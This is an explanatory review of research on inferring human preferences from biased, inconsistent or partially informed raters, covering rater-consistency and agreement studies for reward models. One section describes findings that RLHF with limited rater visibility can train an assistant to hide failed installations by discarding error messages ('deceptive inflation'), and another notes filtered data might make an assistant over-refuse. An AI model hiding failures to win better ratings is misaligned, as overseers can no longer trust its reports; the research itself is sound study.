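A developer who knows what kind of mistakes a person makes can try to allow for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A learner that treats the smoker's mistakes as random will infer that he wants to smoke. It may predict his behaviour well but still be wrong about what he values.

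Evans and colleagues modelled a person walking around a small map to find somewhere to eat. She attaches a utility to each restaurant and usually takes the step with the highest expected utility. The model adds two sources of systematic error.

The first is false belief. The walker in the model assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, such as a 90% probability that the noodle shop is open. She plans her route based on these probabilities and revises them when she arrives and finds the shop closed.

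The second is time inconsistency, which the model represents by hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k equal to 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

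A "naive" walker doesn't foresee such changes of mind, so she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees them and takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The learning algorithm considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and favours those that make the observed route more probable. It often finds several plausible explanations for the same route. If the noodle shop is closed, for example, a walker who took the long route might have been avoiding donuts, or she might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

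Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew the restaurants, and showed them earlier trips suggesting that she liked the cafe best. These judges found temptation, or the wish to avoid it, the most plausible explanation of her route. In a second experiment, 71 people explained a route without being given this background. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest.

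In the third experiment, the walker ate at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, while the usual formula gives about 14 for a group this small. Both ranges include 50%, so the judges may have been evenly split.

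Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because the walker was invented and had no real preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. Their method assumes that people err in the ways the model describes. A developer can test this fairly easily for false beliefs by asking a rater what she thinks the maximum dose is. Impatience is harder to test, because the algorithm infers it from the same choices it uses to infer the person's utilities.

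A related approach changes how much each choice counts. In a common version of the Bradley–Terry formula, a number representing the rater's rationality multiplies the score gap. If a learner sets this number near zero for a suspect choice, it learns almost nothing from that choice. This is a gentle form of filtering because it never treats a choice of A as evidence for B. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that altering this number improves reward learning even when bias detection is imperfect. It also acknowledges a risk of paternalism when a language model decides what is true despite what a person has explicitly said.

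### Telling preferences from mistakes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warned that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) for a learner that doesn't know in advance what kinds of mistakes a person makes.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and her planner, p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. Together, the two produce her policy, π, which is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the learner already knows the whole policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

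Any reward function is consistent with a person's behaviour, because there is a possible planner that produces that behaviour whatever she wants. The learner can already predict everything she does, so more observation can't help.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then describe three absurd explanations that are very short once a program contains the policy:

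- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always makes the worst choice by her own standard.

No explanation that fits the policy can be much shorter than these absurd ones. A program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so any pair that fits must contain at least as much information as the policy. The absurd pairs contain almost nothing more.

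The argument also applies to a sensible explanation, in which a person wants to maximise a reward function R and makes ordinary human mistakes in pursuing it. Reversing the sign of R, and having the planner reverse the sign of any reward function it receives, leaves her behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. A preference for simpler explanations therefore doesn't distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and errs systematically.

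Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human error would have to explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's account of her own values can change with the order of the questions. A sensible explanation would have to settle such matters, and the policy alone doesn't determine the answers. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is a single character.

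The inference can work if researchers add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Researchers can't derive one from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and they take this as a sign that people share such assumptions. A survey could test whether raters share a particular assumption, but not whether it is correct.

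This is less of an obstacle for some judgements than for others. A rater who picks the wrong dose may want accurate advice and have misjudged it, or want inaccurate advice and have judged it correctly. Her choice fits both explanations, but few people would object if a developer assumed the first. It is much more contentious to assume she made a mistake if she marks B down for its extra caution.

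### Intervening instead of watching

A developer can also test raters by rewriting answer A in a hesitant tone, keeping its figure the same, and asking them to compare it with B again. If A's share falls from 62% to 27%, the confident tone had raised the log-odds of choosing A by about 1.5. This measures the effect of tone, but the developer still needs a normative assumption to call it a bias, because some people may want a confident answer even after thinking about it.

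Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study when experiments can reveal a bias that choices alone cannot. Their simulated user repeatedly picks from several options, sees whether each attempt succeeds, and learns which option works best. An observer sees the user's choices but not the results.

Suppose a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that works 20% of the time will seem to her to work 60% of the time, because she counts half of the 80% that fail as successes. She chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the option really worked 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no analysis of the choices can tell these two users apart. In their simulations, the methods they tried did no better than guessing, even with 800 choices per user.

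Confirmation bias is easier to detect. The surer a user with this bias is that an option is good, the more of its failures she ignores. If the observer makes a user's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one persists. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types almost completely. When the observer couldn't control which option the user tried, separating them took 27 rounds.

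The test relies on the bias growing with the user's confidence, and it can fail if the bias is fixed. Whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias is an open question. Biechy and colleagues did not test people, and they expect 16 failures in a row to frustrate real users or drive them away. They would prohibit observers from fabricating outcomes. A gentler experiment is to show a rater the package leaflet and ask again, though a rater who still chooses A may simply not believe the leaflet.

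### Models of the rater that are nearly right

No model of a rater will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a small error does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) answer this question for algorithms that learn from how people perform a task, rather than from how they compare answers. Such an algorithm assumes a model of how people act and chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

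The first result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal, and to any set of demonstrations. A person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards.

The proof chooses this person's bias to fit the data. It takes a tiny range around each demonstrated action and makes actions in those ranges much more likely, but only if the person has one particular true reward. The ranges are so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes, but every action in the learner's data comes from one of them. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data.

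Their second result limits the error if both the real person and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity:

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model}$$

The model's average error is how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, in the situations she actually meets. The constant c is larger when changes in the reward affect her behaviour more sharply. Roughly, the condition is that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. For example, improving the chocolate won't make someone who already prefers it to vanilla switch to vanilla.

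This can fail. Hong and colleagues describe a simple map on which moving up is the best choice when a reward setting is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. By contrast, a confidence bonus of 0.1 in the dose question can reverse only pairs whose true scores differ by less than 0.1. The bonus of 1.5 does so much harm because it can reverse pairs with much larger differences.

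Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated biases and with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the intended landing site improved as its model of the players changed from a near-perfect pilot to one closer to their actual behaviour. Small errors in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

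The researchers could measure this improvement because they had chosen the landing site and so knew the players' goal. Log-concavity is a claim about how people's behaviour would change if they wanted something else. Experimenters can test it in a game by giving players different goals, but they can't give raters different values about medical advice. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data and a correct model of the person would identify a single reward, so they don't address the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

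Another option is to change the raters to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments of this kind, some of which train people to judge according to a chosen formula. One common formula adds up the rewards within a clip of behaviour. If all the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every moment changes none of the predicted choices, but it can change whether a robot should finish quickly or take its time. A formula based on regret, which compares behaviour with the best available, avoids this problem. A developer can test whether trained raters follow the formula, but a rater who consistently rewards confidence would also pass.

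### Raters who see only part of the work

An assistant that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the rater's sight. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to install two programs while the rater sees only a log. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error message, unless the assistant has used a command that discards such messages. A rater who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or hid a failure. If she tends to assume that it skipped the step, hiding the failure earns a better rating than showing it, and training encourages the assistant to hide failures.

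Lang and colleagues describe two failures, deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the assistant scores better by making the rater overestimate its work. In overjustification, the assistant does worse work to stop the rater underestimating it, for example by filling the log with details she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and ordinary RLHF favours a worse assistant over the best one, the favoured assistant must show at least one of these failures.

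A developer who knows what the rater believes can try to correct for her mistaken beliefs, but this doesn't always work. The rater's choices reveal only the average value of the events she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant chose to discard error messages. Suppose she thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 4 points. Each case might be worth 4 points, or one might be worth 10 and the other −2. No number of comparisons can distinguish these possibilities, and a learner that wrongly gives 10 points to discarding error messages would train the assistant to do it.

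In other situations the rater's choices and beliefs together determine all the values, up to a constant. Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated rater. A learner that allowed for the rater's limited view found the best behaviour in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none. They also prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values, provided the values would otherwise be fully determined. Developers can test their assumptions about beliefs by asking raters what they think happened, and can avoid some of the problem by paying a few raters to read the full logs.

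*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes raters' beliefs in terms of features that matter to them, because raters don't form beliefs about every step an assistant takes. In an early experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that a rater believed this can treat the rating as praise for grasping the ball.

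The same idea can correct a judgement in the dose question. Suppose the rater cares only about accuracy and brevity, and wrongly believes that A's figure is correct. She thinks both answers are accurate but only A is brief, so if she puts A 2 points above B, brevity is worth 2 points to her. That comparison doesn't show how much she values accuracy, so the developer also shows her answer C, which is as brief as A but gives a figure that she knows is wrong. If she puts A 3 points above C, accuracy is worth 3 points to her. The developer can now score the answers by their real features. A gets 2 points for brevity and B gets 3 for accuracy, so B is better by the rater's own standard.

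Answer C was necessary because the first comparison couldn't reveal the value of accuracy. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that, for raters who score what they see, the ambiguity disappears if every feature combination that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believes she sees. They accept that nobody can list a real rater's features exactly, and propose using large AI models to describe her beliefs more flexibly, which they leave for others to test. Even in the simple example, the correction needs two facts that the rater's choices don't contain. She can tell the developer that she believed A's figure, but someone has to look up the correct dose.

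## Studies that ask the same rater twice

Developers usually can't see what a rater believes, but they can ask her the same question again. This is one of the easiest checks on a judgement because it requires no expert and no known correct answer. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice.

### What repetition can test

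A developer could repeat the comparison in the dose question in several ways. She could show the rater answers A and B today and again next week to test stability over time. She could ask which answer is more helpful, and later which would assist the user more, to see whether the wording matters. She could also swap the two columns to test the effect of order, or test the rater on related items, such as a confident wrong answer about a different drug.

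The simplest measure of consistency is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer. People can't be expected to repeat an exact score on a 100-point scale, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest treating scores up to 15 points apart as the same. With two options, a rater who answers at random will repeat her earlier answer half the time, so 50% consistency is a very poor result.

Some inconsistency is normal, even for a rater who fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. If she picks A with probability p on each occasion, and the two choices are independent, the chance that she gives the same answer twice is

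$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With a score gap of 1, p is 73% and she changes her answer on 39% of repeats. She changes it on 21% with a gap of 2 and on about 1% with a gap of 5. Frequent changes on close pairs are therefore not a concern. Changes are more worrying when one answer is much better than the other, or when they depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question.

Asking the same rater twice can't show whether two raters understand a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other comforting. Both can answer consistently, but a developer who averages their scores will be mixing two different measurements. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or comparing statistically how different groups respond to the same items.

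### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political survey questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, which suggested that many respondents had no opinion and had answered anyway. Later research by Jon Krosnick suggests that people give such answers, known as non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results substantially.

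The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Choosing had drawn their attention to different features of the gambles than pricing had.

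The two explanations lead to different advice. If a rater has constructed her preference, asking her several times shows how she tends to weigh the considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. If she has no attitude, the average of her answers is meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues also object to training on choices that depend on wording or order, because a reward model could learn to respond to these too.

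Converse's findings may not apply to most ratings of AI answers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

### Near-repeats in two datasets

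Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice, to find out how often raters contradict themselves. PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024) contains people's scores for chatbot answers. PluriHarms (Li et al., 2026) contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are.

The search used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a measure called cosine similarity is 1 when the lists match. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

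By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated the inconsistency rate for each rater, and the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few bad raters.

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. If only a fifth of all pairs are inconsistent, the median rater is unlikely to be inconsistent more than half the time. The median probably comes from a much larger pool in an appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent.

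This larger pool probably exaggerates the problem. The rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar, perhaps because many pairs combine similar prompts with different answers. A rater who scores different answers differently isn't being inconsistent. Even in the smaller pool, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers.

The rates also depend on the cut-offs. With a looser similarity threshold of 0.6, 54% of PRISM pairs and 37% of PluriHarms pairs count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. If the difference has to exceed two standard deviations of the rater's own score differences, these rates fall to 21% and 15%.

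### Different scores for identical answers

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted them into four types, each with its own recommended treatment:

| Type | Cases | Example | Proposed handling |
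|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
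| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training, with methods that allow people to differ |

The 57% is a share of only the cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes amount to less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. The true figure could be higher, because raters with no opinion can also score consistently, for example by giving every greeting 50 out of 100.

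The classification also required considerable judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and whether there were several reasonable ways to evaluate it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of those involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but it is partly a product of their method, because they considered the type of content when classifying each case. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

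Distinguishing inattention from a change in judgement is still useful, because they call for different remedies. A rater who scores an empty reply at 47 has probably not read it, and clearer instructions or an attention check might help. Neither would help much with a rater who finds the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive another. A developer could instead ask her separately whether the reply is fair and whether it answers the question.

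### Different wordings of the same request

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On these three, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one rater scored one prompt about a nuclear reactor 100 and the other 0. The first asked for steps to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The second asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

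The average scores show whether such shifts cancel out. On two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters shifted by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49. Random error could produce this pattern. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters shifted by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 80 to 65. If the requests are equivalent, the drop is a systematic effect of wording.

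That is open to dispute, because one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. A rater might reasonably think a request to increase reactivity rapidly and ignore alarms is worse than one to maximise power output. The other four pairs partly avoid this problem, because one prompt in each seemed clearly more harmful. Raters scored these pairs the wrong way round by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. For example, one rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version that asked about the cat's injuries. Those scores are hard to explain by the rater's values, though the rater may have misunderstood the scale.

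### Repeated choices about kidney patients

Two studies of kidney transplants deliberately repeated questions, which removed the need to search for near-matches. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had earlier proposed correcting people's judgements about transplants, co-authored both.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in a second, which used more complicated cases.

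In the second study, people made the same choice on the easy pairs more than 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, 12–14% of answers went against the person's own more common choice. The abstract gives a range of 10–18% for both studies, but the detailed results show about 10–14% on pairs that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

These percentages measure how often people depart from their usual choice, so they understate how often two answers from the same person would differ. If someone picks her usual patient 86% of the time, and each choice is independent, two of her answers would differ about 24% of the time.

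Boerstler and colleagues looked for reasons why people changed their answers. Misclicks probably explain little, because people in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On one hard pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Having too much to compare doesn't fully explain the changes, since one easy pair differed on as many features as the hard ones and was 99% stable.

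The best explanation was that the hard pairs were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used those weights to estimate how far apart that person would place the two patients. On the hard pairs, people's answers were more stable when this gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. Such a link can be an artefact, because erratic choices shrink the estimated weights and make every decision look close. They avoided this by scaling each person's weights to the same overall size.

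Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. On average they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and least stable when some features favoured one patient and some the other. People who considered many features changed their answers more than people who relied on a few.

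Participants in both studies were members of the public with no stake in the outcome. Surgeons or patients might answer more consistently, or might struggle more with close calls. The people who returned for later sessions may also have been more conscientious than those who dropped out.

### Reflection or noise

Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes aren't just random noise, because people change their answers more often when they find a decision difficult. The link with difficulty isn't enough to show this, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats changes as random and also predicts that most will happen on close calls.

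Their evidence of drift is more persuasive. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for new pairs of patients. The predictions tended to match less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). If people were only making independent random mistakes, the length of the gap wouldn't matter.

Boerstler and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. These figures are not quite comparable, because each single-session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Even when a computer applied one fixed rule to every pair, models of its separate sessions agreed on only 89%.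 The small gap between 80% and 73% may therefore understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

The most stable participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. This drift may mean that they had worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers more trustworthy, or that they had become tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make their earlier answers better. Developers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

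Another 153 participants were unstable by both measures. They changed their answers to repeated pairs, and the models of their sessions differed. They continued to use many features, but the importance of each changed considerably between sessions. Models trained on their individual answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher than models of the most stable group. The unstable group's models also tended to make more errors on questions further in time from the training data.

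A person can also give different answers without changing her mind. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick either one. A rater who is indifferent between two responses from an assistant will likewise appear to prefer one if she has to choose. Letting her declare a tie avoids this. If she does care which is better and still gives conflicting judgements, the developer could show her both judgements and ask which she stands by.

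### Repeated comparisons of an assistant's answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which used personal information about them. Three days later, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68.0%.

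People who had originally called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". This difference would be expected if slight preferences are close calls, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes may also have been minor, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a change.

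The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences when they built and tested their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which someone had preferred one answer. This filter makes the data cleaner but removes the close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two options, so the least stable judgements may also be the most informative.

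Low repeatability also limits how accurate a reward model can appear to be. If raters repeat a share s of their choices, and their two answers are independent, no model can correctly predict more than this share of new choices:

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2s - 1}}{2}$$

If raters make the same choice both times on 68% of pairs, a model can predict at most 80% of their choices, even if it knows every rater's usual choice on every pair. A model that scores 75% on such data might therefore have little room for improvement.

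Asking about one criterion at a time might make ratings more stable, because an overall rating lets a person weigh the criteria differently each time. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, show that overall ratings mix criteria. Eight raters scored how similar 90 pairs of AI answers were overall, then scored the pairs separately for meaning and form in a second round. The overall scores depended mainly on meaning (a correlation of 0.71 after allowing for form), but also on form (0.33 after allowing for meaning). These correlations don't establish that people give more stable answers when they rate the two separately.

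### Consistency as a filter

Developers could routinely repeat questions when they collect preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't remember her first answer. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers could then exclude inconsistent raters, or multiply each rater's contribution to the reward model's loss by a reliability score.

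They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify a rater who answers almost at random, but not to rank the others. A rater who matches herself 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats. With 100 repeats, the likely range narrows to about 72–88%.

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to see what such a filter might do. Since the dataset has no exact repeats, they measured how much each rater's scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy. Three language models assigned prompts to topics, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and topic, they divided the variance of her scores by the variance they would expect from a random selection of her scores:

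$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the topic}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of her scores}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same topic. A ratio near 1 means her scores vary as much within a topic as across topics.

The more consistent raters, those with below-median ratios, gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Across raters, the correlation between ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent raters would change whose views count as well as how noisy the data are. The average harm score would rise, and an assistant trained on the remaining scores might refuse more requests.

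The paper reports that this filter also reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The simulation drew five raters at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. Any change of raters would probably reverse some verdicts, because a few votes can decide a close one.

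A ceiling effect may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Suppose two raters score five prompts on a harmful topic and five harmless prompts on other topics, and both would repeat every score exactly. The strict rater gives the harmful prompts 80, 95, 100, 100 and 100, where 100 is the maximum. The lenient rater gives them 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Both give the harmless prompts 0. The inconsistency ratio is about 0.03 for the strict rater and about 0.3 for the lenient rater, who therefore looks ten times less consistent even though she has only distinguished more finely between degrees of harm. Comparing each rater with her own overall variance does not remove this effect.

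The ratio is therefore a poor substitute for asking raters the same question twice. A filter based on exact repeats might still favour strict raters, since people who give nearly everything 100 will also reliably repeat their scores. A developer could check for this bias by comparing strict and lenient raters only on prompts that both score near the middle of the scale.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that the strict raters are right about harm. They may have thought more carefully, or they may apply a simple rule to every prompt that mentions a sensitive topic. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it as an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model.

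In the same study, a rater's age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen raters. In the statistical model, differences between topics accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for only about a ninth. Some of the topic differences may arise because certain topics contain prompts that vary more in severity. But if the same person is consistent on one topic and erratic on another, dropping all of her ratings discards good judgements along with bad ones.

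## Studies of agreement between raters

A rater who makes the same judgement twice may just be repeating a mistake, so developers also compare raters with one another. When several raters choose the same answer, their agreement can be evidence that the answer is better, but how strong that evidence is depends on why they agreed.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is how often two raters make the same choice. It can look impressive when there are few options, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

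$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters chose at random but used each option as often as they really do. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A variant, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

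Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair of reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428 and an average Cohen's kappa of 0.412. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which would be 50% if the experts chose both options equally often. In that case, kappa would be (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.43.

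These experts worked under good conditions. They all had at least a master's degree, read both reports in full and were encouraged to spend 10–15 minutes on each pair. But the researchers had removed reports with obvious faults and kept the best two for each question, so the reports in many pairs were probably close in quality.

Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute the differences to how easily a reader can verify the claims. The gap is smaller in raw agreement, which would be about 75% for law and 67% for the arts if raters used the options equally often. Lv and colleagues also flagged any batch of ratings with a kappa below 0.4 for review. A developer who applied that threshold to whole topics would flag daily life and the arts, where taste probably matters most.

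Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that their best model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But they tested the model against the majority vote of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's choice. If experts split 83% to 17% on every pair, two of them would agree about 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular report would match the majority vote 92% of the time. The bound is as low as 71.4% only if the experts all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. The model may have much more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

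Kappa can mislead when raters nearly always choose the same option. Two people checked 400 test situations for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems use remembered preferences. On one check they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because both accepted almost everything, and chance would have produced 97.77% agreement. The figures imply that they rejected nine situations in total and never the same one, so their high agreement was no evidence that either could recognise a bad situation.

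### Agreement in recent datasets

How much raters agree depends heavily on the task. In *MKA* (2026), raters decide whether professional work done by AI systems meets specific factual criteria, such as a calculated value falling within a tolerance. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, raters choose among four labels, and in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), they record how strongly they prefer one answer to another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the individual ratings behind two earlier datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

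| Source | What raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether work meets a factual criterion | 99.8% |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of professional work is better | 71% |
| Lv and colleagues | Which research report is better | 71.4% |
| *SocialArena* | Which of four labels fits a pair of answers | 56.7%, calculated from its published counts |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | How strongly they prefer an answer | Weighted kappa of 0.890 |
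| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | The same, in MultiPref | Weighted kappa of 0.268 |
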